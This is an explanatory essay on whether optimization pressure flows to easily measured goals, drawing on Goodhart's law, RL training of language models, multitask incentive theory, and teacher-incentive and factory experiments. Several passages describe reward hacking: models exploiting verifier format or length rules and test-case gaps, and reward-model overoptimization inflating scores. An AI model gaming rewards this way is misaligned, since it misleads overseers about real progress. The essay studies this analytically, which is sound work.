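# Does optimization pressure move toward the objectives that are easiest to measure?

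## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A long-standing claim holds that when people try to improve several things at once, they mostly improve the ones they can check and make too little progress on the others. Usually only some goals are easy to check. A headteacher wants pupils to do arithmetic correctly and to enjoy learning, but only the arithmetic has an answer key. The developers of a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, want it to produce correct sums and clear explanations, but only the sums can be checked against a key.

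Optimization pressure is the influence that an incentive or a training signal has on behaviour. It shows in where people put their effort, or in how training changes a model. An objective is checkable if a test, rule or program can easily and reliably score whether it has been met. Uncheckable objectives, which have no such test, either go unrewarded or are rewarded using someone's judgement or a model trained to approximate that judgement.

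A prominent example came from mathematics in September 2026. Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They object to AI companies using famous open problems as a benchmark. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI settled one of the biggest of those problems. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but they argue that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work because a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, a student could read it in a textbook. An AI company can now get a solution without the insight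 or the work of discussing and simplifying it.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The proof classifying the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a group of mathematicians, and he does not think that is necessarily a fault.

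We can count solved problems but have no score for mathematical understanding. The declaration is good evidence that very able observers see a gap opening between the two, but we cannot tell from it whether understanding has shrunk or has only grown more slowly than the list of theorems.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the worry its best-known general form, now called Campbell's law, in 1976. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Soviet factories made the heaviest nails they could when their targets were set by weight, and the smallest when targets were set by quantity. Campbell took this evidence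 seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People often use Goodhart's law and Campbell's law interchangeably, but Goodhart's is about the measure becoming unreliable. A measure can also stay accurate and still draw effort away from everything else. Campbell's remark about distorted activity allows for that possibility, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later included it in a formal model of how people divide their effort.

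Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied the worry to machine learning. He contrasted easy-to-measure goals with hard-to-measure ones, such as persuading someone with helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Trial and error works well for persuasion, since a campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. It works badly for helping a voter judge whether a candidate would bring about the society the voter wants. Christiano predicted that machine learning "will widen the gap" because it can search through far more strategies than people can. He expected people to patch the measures until the patching became too complicated for human reasoning. In the end, he thought, a police force might lower complaints by suppressing them. This is a severe forecast, in which the unmeasured goal is eventually harmed. It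 also depends on how soon results arrive, since Christiano's easy goals are those that someone can measure "over short time periods".

AI researcher Jason Wei gives a more optimistic version of the claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

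Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark without agreed, fast, scalable and low-noise scoring would struggle to become popular. That leaves very few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the record shows that AI does well on checkable tasks but provides little evidence that checkability is the reason. The law also implies less harm than Christiano's forecast. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much further ahead on verifiable tasks, but his argument doesn't imply that training on them makes a model worse at anything else.

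### Pressure inside a training run and the choice of what to train

Wei argues that being able to verify solutions to a task is equivalent to being able to build a training environment for it. If this is right, a model could become strong at mathematics and remain ordinary at essays simply because its developers could score mathematics and filled the training run with it. In that case, optimization pressure would not have moved from essays to mathematics during the run, because the run contained no essays.

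The stronger version of the claim concerns joint training, in which developers train one model on several rewards or tasks in the same run. The question is whether the updates still go mostly to mathematics when the essays also earn a reward. Schools have the same two levels. A legislature decides which subjects to test, and a teacher then decides how to divide the fixed hours in a week.

The finished model looks much the same whether developers left essays out of training or the mathematics reward crowded out the essay reward, but the remedies differ. In the first case, developers can add essays. In the second, adding more essays may achieve little until someone changes how the rewards combine. Telling the cases apart requires a controlled comparison of the same model trained on essays alone, on mathematics alone, and on both. The Fields medallists' complaint is mostly about AI companies'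 choice of problem-solving as the benchmark.

### What can happen to the goals

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 70 and its essay rating from 50 to 53. Whether the mathematics training held essays back depends on what the rating would have been if the same effort had gone into essays alone. If it would have been 60, this is relative neglect, meaning that the unmeasured goal improves, but more slowly than the measured one or than it would have otherwise. The second comparison is much more useful, because mathematics scores and essay ratings have no common unit. If the essay rating had dropped to 45, that would be absolute decline. Essays might also improve more with the mathematics training than without it, if practice at careful reasoning carries over.

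Score inflation is a rise in a score beyond the improvement in the goal it measures. If the model gains 30 points on the benchmark and only 15 on fresh problems of the same kind and difficulty, half the gain is inflation. The fresh problems serve as an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising. Inflation and neglect can each occur without the other. Texarkana's contractors produced inflation. A school that teaches honest mathematics in the hours it used to give to music may have an accurate mathematics score while its students become worse at music.

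### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several responses, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. A scorer gives each response a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The loop repeats with new prompts to maximize the expected reward.

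For a checkable objective, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that applies a rule such as comparing the final answer with a reference. It commonly returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

For tone, helpfulness or clarity, developers more often use a reward model, itself a trained model, which scores whole responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how developers make one. Human annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. The reward model then learns scores that predict these choices, usually on the assumption that

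probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A lead of one point means people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary. There is also no natural way to convert these points to a verifier's "1 for correct", so a developer who wants to combine the two scores has to choose a conversion rate.

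GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns rewards into updates by comparing responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which expresses how much better it scored than expected and sets how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If only response A is correct among four responses to a mathematics problem, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.

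| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training pushes A up by three times as much as it pushes each of the others down. As Shen and colleagues stress, it also applies A's 1.73 to every token in A, whether or not that token contributed to the right answer. So if A is curt and badly explained, training reinforces those qualities as much as the algebra. Training therefore also changes qualities that nobody scores, in whichever direction correlates with correctness.

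Reward density is how often a reward distinguishes between a model's responses and so gives the model something to learn from. (Shen and colleagues use the phrase differently, for how many positions within a single response receive a score.) If all four responses in a group are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from the group. When a model solves a problem half the time, seven in eight groups of four will contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 5%, fewer than one in five will.

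### No reward, or a noisy one

Because of these mechanics, it matters whether an uncheckable goal has no reward or a poor one. With no reward, performance on the goal changes only as a by-product of training on something else. Standard GRPO penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, normally an earlier version of itself, which should give unrewarded qualities some protection. Shen and colleagues describe a variant, DAPO, that drops this penalty because its designers expect long training in reasoning to take the model far from where it began.

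A noisy reward still puts optimization pressure on the goal, though perhaps in the wrong direction. Suppose a reward model scores four essays 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The resulting update is about as large as one for a sum marked right or wrong, even if differences of 0.01 are meaningless. Random errors of this kind should partly cancel over many prompts and mainly slow learning.

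Systematic errors in the reward model do not cancel out. Training favours the responses that the reward model overrates, and Liu and colleagues point out that these may be of a kind that was rare or absent in the human comparisons used to train it. A reward model that looks accurate on its test data can therefore still steer a model towards padded or mannered answers that people dislike. This produces score inflation on the uncheckable goal, which may look like progress to anyone who watches only the reward.

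According to Shen and colleagues, models can game a verifier without solving the task by exploiting a rule about format or length, or a gap in a set of test cases. Reward models are more vulnerable to this, but checkability is a matter of degree, and a checkable score can still miss much of what people want. A verifier that correctly grades a sum still doesn't measure tone or helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback.

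### Explanations that compete with measurability

Measurability, in the strict sense, is how reliably a score tracks its goal. If measurability attracts optimization pressure, then making a score noisier while holding everything else fixed should shift effort to other objectives. In practice, reliability rarely varies on its own. Wei's conditions combine it with speed, scale and the ability to rank answers, so a task can satisfy his law for several reasons at once.

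A competing explanation is that optimization favors the objectives that are easiest to improve. Arithmetic may improve faster than essay writing because progress comes more easily there, whoever does the scoring. In one of Campbell's examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. Staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Every placement counted the same, so measurability cannot explain which clients lost out. A good test would compare progress on a hard task that can be checked with progress on an easy task that can't.

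Reward density can favour either the checkable or the uncheckable goal. When the model almost never solves a problem, a verifier returns zeros for nearly every attempt, whereas a reward model will nearly always score four essays differently. Liu and colleagues write that verifiable rewards are often less noisy, but that positive ones may be rare. On difficult problems, density should therefore draw pressure towards the uncheckable goal. If the checkable goal still gains more on those problems, density is not the reason.

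Reward variance, the spread of the scores, matters when developers add rewards together before computing advantages. If a correctness reward is either 0 or 1 and an essay score varies only by hundredths, correctness will decide almost every ranking. This can happen even when the essay score is precise, because the spread of a score doesn't show how reliable it is. An experimenter can rescale the two rewards to the same spread, and if essay quality is no longer neglected, unreliable measurement was not the cause.

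The remaining term is weight or stakes, meaning how much a developer counts each reward or what a school stands to lose. Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census, both of which are head counts. People trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell argued that this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. In school accountability, measurement and stakes are hard to separate, because a government that introduces a test and punishes schools for poor results changes both at once. Separating them requires a subject in which pupils are tested but the results have no consequences for the school.

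## The economic model of divided effort and the experiments that tested it

Economists often describe paid work as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about their own effort than the principal does. In the textbook model, the agent has a single task, and a bonus makes them work harder at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, so a bonus also changes how the agent divides effort among them.

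One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's main examples is whether American schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected a bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. They showed that the opponents can be right even when the test measures basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money. The answer depends largely on whether working on one task makes the other harder or easier.

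### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. A test captures only t₁, with some random error. The school pays a bonus of B per unit of t₁. Nobody measures t₂, but the teacher enjoys that kind of teaching and gets a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave the cost of effort general. A simple formula is enough to show the mechanism:

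cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last, and k describes how the tasks interact. When k is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as happens when both require the same hours. When k is negative, the tasks are complements, and effort on one makes effort on the other easier. For example, a teacher who has prepared a careful arithmetic lesson may find it easier to lead a discussion of the same material.

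The teacher chooses t₁ and t₂ to make B·t₁ + t₂ − cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort brings in exactly what it costs:

B = t₁ + k·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + k·t₁

Solving the two equations gives

t₁ = (B − k) / (1 − k²) and t₂ = (1 − k·B) / (1 − k²).

| k | Bonus B | Basic skills t₁ | Thinking skills t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
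| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With k at 0.5, raising the bonus from 1 to 1.5 halves the effort on thinking skills. Total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.67, so the headteacher would see a harder-working teacher and better test results even as the unmeasured goal declined. A bonus of 2 would reduce t₂ to zero. With k at −0.5, raising the bonus from 1 to 1.5 increases t₂ from 2 to 2.33, and effort on basic skills rises by twice as much. The model therefore predicts that unmeasured goals suffer only when k is positive, so applying it requires finding out the sign of k in each case.

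The random error in the test does not appear in either solution. A teacher who expects to earn B for each unit of effort works equally hard whether the test is precise or noisy, because the noise adds only random variation to her pay. Measurability matters earlier, when the school sets the bonus. People dislike risky income, so a noisy test makes a large bonus expensive for the school to offer, and without a test the school has nothing to base a bonus on. The model implies that if an experimenter made a score noisier but kept the pay rate the same, effort would not change. Measurability could still explain why employers pay for some things and not others.

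### When a fixed wage is best

A school that understands all this will set B below what basic skills are worth to it, provided the tasks are substitutes. With an exact test, the best bonus in the example is

B = v₁ − k·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values the school places on a unit of each kind of teaching. If both are worth 2, the school should pay 2 when the tasks are independent. It should pay only 1 when k is 0.5, because every unit of basic-skills teaching it buys costs it half a unit of the other kind. When k is −0.5 it should pay 3, more than the basic skills are worth in themselves. Error in the test, combined with a teacher's dislike of risk, pulls all these figures towards zero.

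Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus is exactly zero by assuming that the tasks are perfect substitutes, so that the employee cares only about the total amount of work. They also assume that people like working up to a point. An employee on a fixed wage therefore works up to that point and is willing to divide the effort as the employer asks. Even a small bonus on one task moves all the effort to that task. If the other task is essential, the work is then worth nothing to the employer.

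Their example is a builder who renovates a home. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. In the model, the owner should pay a fixed price with no reward for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This fits practice. Clauses that reward punctuality are surprisingly rare in home renovation, where delays are frequent and disruptive, and common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can monitor its quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and this would void a deadline clause.

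The model treats effort on different tasks as perfect substitutes, which guarantees that a bonus on one task takes effort from the rest. This part of the model therefore cannot be evidence that real bonuses do so. The case for a fixed wage also assumes that people do decent work without a bonus. If staff do almost nothing on a fixed wage, their employer has much less to lose by adding a bonus.

### Separate jobs and secret formulas

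Employers can also change how they divide tasks among workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers who share many small tasks, and prove that each task should belong to only one of them. The tasks that are easiest to measure should all go to one worker, who gets strong bonuses and works harder. The other should get the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. Strong bonuses are then safe because the worker who receives them has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for discussion, and AI developers can similarly train separate specialist models.

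This remedy has limits. An employer cannot make one worker responsible for assembling a clock quickly and another for assembling the same clock carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that they exaggerate how freely employers can regroup tasks.

Incentives are also harder to design when workers have a favourite task and the employer doesn't know which it is. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014) study a worker who has two measurable tasks and finds one easier, while the employer needs both done. They prove that no openly announced pay rule of the usual linear kind, and no menu of such rules, will persuade workers to put effort into both tasks whichever one they find easier. Keeping workers uncertain about the pay formula can achieve this.

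Suppose the employer announces that one task will pay 3 per unit and the other 1, and that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which is which. A worker who produces ten units of a single task gets either 30 or 10, while a worker who produces five of each gets 20 either way. The average is the same, so only workers who dislike risk have a reason to balance their effort. The employer can add to the pressure by looking at the results before choosing which task gets the higher rate, because then the more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely that task is to earn it.

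Opacity exposes even a perfectly balanced worker to extra risk. If errors in measuring the two tasks are independent and each has variance σ², rates of 3 and 1 give the worker's pay a variance of (9 + 1)σ² = 10σ². An announced rate of 2 for both tasks gives (4 + 4)σ² = 8σ². Workers want compensation for the extra risk, which disappears when the two errors always move together and hardly matters when the errors are small. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is more likely to be worthwhile in both of these cases. It also helps if the employer has a great need for balance, if the worker's preference between the tasks is weak, and if the worker dislikes risk enough to respond. If the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, an announced formula can do better.

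Their result is a theorem about pay rather than a finding from a workplace, though the practice it describes is old. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham recommended hiding the content of civil service examinations so that candidates would study everything. But a secret formula can only include things that someone can score. It would stop a teacher from preparing pupils for arithmetic and skipping geometry, but it would give the teacher no reason to encourage curiosity.

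### What factory workers did when nobody checked quality

Testing the model requires measuring the neglected task without the workers' knowledge. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012 (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015). The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and accessories for GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made a faulty one. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit secretly, away from the workshop or after hours, and to trace each defect to its maker.

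After a baseline period, half the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The researchers set a target that an average worker could reach with effort, and the bonus came to about 40% of base pay. The two groups swapped in the next period.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter, and it raised the defect rate by 72.4%. The second figure needs some care because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to each before taking logarithms. The change is smaller in simple averages, with workers making 1.2% of the possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a difference that just misses the usual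 threshold for statistical significance. These averages aren't ideal either, because they mix sessions with different products. Quality fell by both measures, but from a very high starting point, and workers still made more sound products.

The encouraging letter by itself raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no detectable rise in defects once the researchers compared each worker with their own earlier record. So the workers were able to speed up without becoming careless. With the bonus, they sped up more but worked less carefully.

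The bonus's effects came almost entirely from factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where output rose by 29.0% and defects by 97.0%. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7% and defects showed no significant change. The published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) presents this contrast as a central finding. It fits the idea that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit.

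Piece rates may still harm quality. In the model, a worker on piece rates has already cut back on care, so a further bonus reduces it less. The factories also chose their pay systems to suit their products, and other differences between them could have contributed to the results.

Two studies that Hong and colleagues cite for comparison provide some of the best evidence about measurability. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, Hossain and List paid bonuses for output on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Another group of economists paid the referees of an academic journal to send their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, stayed as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. Neither study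 paid for quality, but quality seems to have held up where someone could see it and might remember it.

These comparisons involve different tasks and readers, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly made quality visible to some managers and not to others. Hong and colleagues also did not test whether workers would have neglected speed just as readily if managers had paid for care instead, though they might have.

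### Two reward schemes for teachers

Holmstrom and Milgrom had teachers in mind, and two large randomized experiments on teacher incentives came to different results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated a Dutch charity's prizes for primary teachers in western Kenya, which ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, evaluated cash bonuses in rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

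| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 100 with individual bonuses, 100 with group bonuses, 100 without |
| Years | 1998 and 1999 | 2005 to 2007 |
| Reward rule | Prizes for the best and most improved schools | 500 rupees per percentage point of average improvement, above a 5-point threshold in the first year |
| Size of reward | 21–43% of a month's salary for winners | About 3% of a year's salary on average |
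| Paid tests | Seven subjects, almost all multiple choice | Mathematics and Telugu, the local language, with mixed formats |
| Unpaid tests | English and mathematics in the second year, mostly fill-in-the-blank | Science and social studies |

By the second year, Kenyan schools in the scheme were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the teachers' prizes. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.) But about two-thirds of the lead came from more pupils sitting the exam. The charity had given absent pupils very low marks, hoping that teachers would try to stop children from dropping out. Teachers found it easier to persuade enrolled pupils to take the exam, which cost a family about $2, than to prevent dropouts. The share of pupils taking the exam rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change.

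Pupils who sat the exam also scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher, on weak statistical evidence. The estimated effect was −0.02 on the charity's own test, which serves as an audit measure because no prizes depended on it. If these estimates are taken at face value, nearly all the gain on the exam was score inflation. Pupils in the scheme improved more on multiple-choice than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that they had learned not to leave blanks. Glewwe and colleagues also found more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were no more likely to be at school. Although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they now set more homework, pupils' reports showed no increase.

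Attendance, homework, classroom practice and the unpaid test scores all stayed roughly the same. If coaching and broader teaching had been strong substitutes, some of these should have fallen.

In India, scores in the paid subjects rose more, by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu after two years. The gains appeared on both new and repeated questions, and on both textbook-style questions and those that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. Scores in the unpaid subjects also rose, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies.

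Science and social studies separate measurement from stakes because pupils were tested in them, as in mathematics, but the results did not count towards the bonus. Teachers knew this by the second year, and they also knew the tests were coming, yet these subjects did not lose out. Because the unrewarded subjects were still tested, the experiment does not directly show what happens to goals that no test can score. The same limit applies in Kenya, where the audit measure was another test, and in the Chinese factories, where an inspector could see defects.

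Muralidharan and Sundararaman then examined how the unpaid subjects had improved. Once they accounted for each pupil's progress in mathematics and Telugu, the bonus schools' advantage in science and social studies almost vanished. Progress in Telugu mattered most for social studies, presumably because a child who reads better understands more of the lesson and the test. The teachers didn't seem to be doing anything special for the unpaid subjects.

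With a negative k, a bonus for reading would lead teachers to put more effort into science as well. Here, better reading seems instead to have improved science results without extra effort from the teacher. After the adjustment, the estimate for science in the second year turned slightly negative, as we would expect if teachers had taken a little effort away from science and the reading gains had more than made up for it. But this is one weak result out of four. The researchers could not randomly assign progress in reading, so a general improvement in teaching might also explain the pattern.

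### Why India differed from Kenya

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why a bonus might do little damage in India: many teachers could have worked harder, and coaching for a test may not be much worse for learning than ordinary lessons. In an invented example, an hour of good teaching adds 3 to learning and 1 to the test score, while an hour of coaching adds 2 to each. A teacher who gives two good hours a day produces learning of 6. If a bonus leads that teacher to give four hours of coaching instead, learning rises to 8 and the score rises from 2 to 8. But if a teacher who already gave four good hours switches entirely to coaching, learning falls from 12 to 8.

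Spare effort doesn't explain very well why Indian and Kenyan teachers behaved differently. About 25% of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were doing any teaching. In the Kenyan sample, teachers were absent from school about 20% of the time and from class 27% of the time. Both groups could have done much more, and attendance didn't rise in either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the Indian teachers who turned up taught harder and more effectively, but the Kenyan observers saw no such change.

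The size of the reward doesn't explain much either. A Kenyan prize was worth roughly 2–4% of a year's salary, close to the Indian average of 3%, although about half the Kenyan schools won nothing. Neither scheme included penalties, whereas Chicago's reform put low-scoring schools on probation.

Sharing the reward looks more important, and there is experimental evidence for this from India. Schools with individual bonuses and schools with group bonuses did about equally well in the first year, but after the second, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and group bonuses by 0.15. Kenya used only school-wide prizes, and a typical school there had twelve teachers, about six of whom taught the grades that counted, while an Indian school had about three. Teachers can more easily leave the work to colleagues when there are more of them. But group bonuses also raised scores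 in India, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

The Kenyan rules also let teachers improve their chances of a prize without teaching better. About 80% of pupils were sitting the exam before the scheme began, and getting more pupils to sit it raised a school's result. In India, an absent pupil also counted against the teacher, but attendance at the tests was no higher in the bonus schools. The Indian formula paid for each additional point of improvement, whereas a Kenyan school with little hope of a prize gained nothing from a small improvement. This suggests that teachers responded to how easy a score was to raise rather than how easy it was to measure, since both schemes rewarded checkable scores and the Kenyan one included a score that was easy to raise.

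Test format may matter as well. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that coaching in multiple-choice technique could have helped Indian pupils even in the unpaid subjects. But the Indian gains in mathematics and Telugu were about as large on questions that weren't multiple choice, though that check doesn't cover science and social studies. The Kenyan data are harder to interpret. In the first year, when the charity's test was also multiple choice, the estimated effects on the paid and unpaid tests were almost identical, at about 0.05, and neither was statistically significant. The gap opened in the second year, when the charity switched to fill-in-the-blank questions, but by then teachers had also had a year to learn how the prizes worked.

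Part of the contrast between Kenya and India may not be real. Kenya's prizes covered all seven exam subjects, so it had no unpaid subject to compare with science in India. The Kenyan estimate for the unpaid test is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.11, and the upper end is as large as India's gain in science. Among pupils who took the exams, the gains in paid scores were also similar, at 0.14 standard deviations in Kenya and 0.15 under India's group bonuses. On this evidence, the individual bonuses and the harder-to-game formula are the most likely reasons for India's better results, but only the comparison of individual and group bonuses comes from random assignment.

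## Chicago's high-stakes tests, 1996 to 2000

Unlike the schemes in Kenya and India, Chicago's 1996 reform included penalties. If scores were low, children could have to repeat a year and teachers could lose their jobs. Tests with these consequences are called high-stakes tests, and Chicago was the first large American city to introduce them across its schools. Its pupils also took low-stakes tests, which carried no such penalties, so researchers can compare the two.

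### The rules for pupils and schools

Chicago used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam used by districts across the United States. Until 1996 the city practised "social promotion", moving pupils up a grade regardless of what they had learned. The new policy required pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach a minimum score in both reading and mathematics, at roughly the 20th percentile nationally. Those who fell short attended six weeks of summer school and retook the test. Those who failed again repeated the grade, except for 15-year-olds, who went to separate "transition" centres.

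In 1997 nearly half the third graders under the rule failed the tests in May, as did about a third of the sixth and eighth graders. Even after the summer retake, about 20% of third graders and 10 to 15% of the older pupils had to repeat the year. The share repeating a year had previously been 1 or 2%, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011), a review of studies of such policies.

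A separate rule for schools covered only reading. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached national norms, the district put the school on probation and could later dismiss or reassign its staff. It put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year. Dismissals were rare at first, but teachers in these schools said they were extremely worried about their jobs.

### How Jacob estimated the effect

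The economist Brian Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, had no untreated Chicago schools to use as a comparison, because the whole district adopted the policy at once. He used records that followed individual pupils over time, and looked at those who reached grades 3, 6 or 8 for the first time between 1993 and 2000. The cohorts before the reform showed him how scores varied with a pupil's background, earlier results, school and neighbourhood, and whether they were already rising or falling. In essence,

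estimated effect = actual score − score predicted from these characteristics and the trend before the reform.

This removes the effect of gradual changes, such as a shift in who attended the city's schools, but not the effect of a sudden, unrelated change in 1997. So Jacob also compared Chicago with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, which had no similar policy and whose scores had moved closely with Chicago's until 1996. A sudden change in national policy or the economy should have shown up in those cities too, but one confined to Chicago would still look like an effect of the reform.

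By 2000, Chicago's pupils were well above the prediction in both subjects. The table gives Jacob's estimates in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

| | Reading, 1998 | Reading, 2000 | Mathematics, 1998 | Mathematics, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Grade 6 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grade 8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Comparing Chicago with other cities gives similar results, about 0.24 in reading and 0.33 in mathematics after adjusting for each city's earlier trend. *The Impact of High-Stakes Testing in Chicago on Student Achievement* uses a different statistical model and also finds substantial gains, which were larger in schools that had previously done badly.

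The estimates for 2000 probably overstate the effect of the incentive alone. Some of those pupils had been to summer school in an earlier grade, and some of the weakest had dropped out of the sample because they were repeating a year. The 1998 estimates are more reliable, and they don't depend much on the assumed trend. Without that trend, the eighth-grade effect in mathematics falls from 0.31 to 0.26. When Jacob uses only years in which pupils took an identical version of the test, the effect is between 0.22 and 0.25.

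### The Illinois test

Pupils also took the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, a state test in the same subjects. Its scores did not affect promotion or probation, so they can serve as an audit measure.

In his 2002 paper, Jacob found no jump in Chicago's scores on the Illinois test. They had been improving before the reform and continued to improve afterward, but slightly more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. The shortfall was largest in the schools with the best previous results, at about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, while the weakest schools showed no significant change. (These figures use the spread between schools, which is narrower than the spread between pupils, so they aren't comparable with the table above.) If pressure to raise Iowa scores had driven out broader learning, the shortfall should have been largest in the weakest schools, which faced the greatest threat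 of probation.

The published version, Jacob's *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005), has somewhat different estimates, which the National Academy of Sciences summarizes. Two years into the reform, eighth graders had gained about 0.2 standard deviations in both subjects on the low-stakes Illinois test. For third and sixth graders, the effect was either negative or small and statistically insignificant. The average over nine combinations of subject, grade and statistical model was 0.04. When the two tests were compared directly in mathematics, the average gain was 0.11 on the Iowa test and 0.04 on the Illinois test. Chicago's gains are commonly said not to have carried over to the low-stakes test, which fits the results for the younger pupils but not for the eighth graders.

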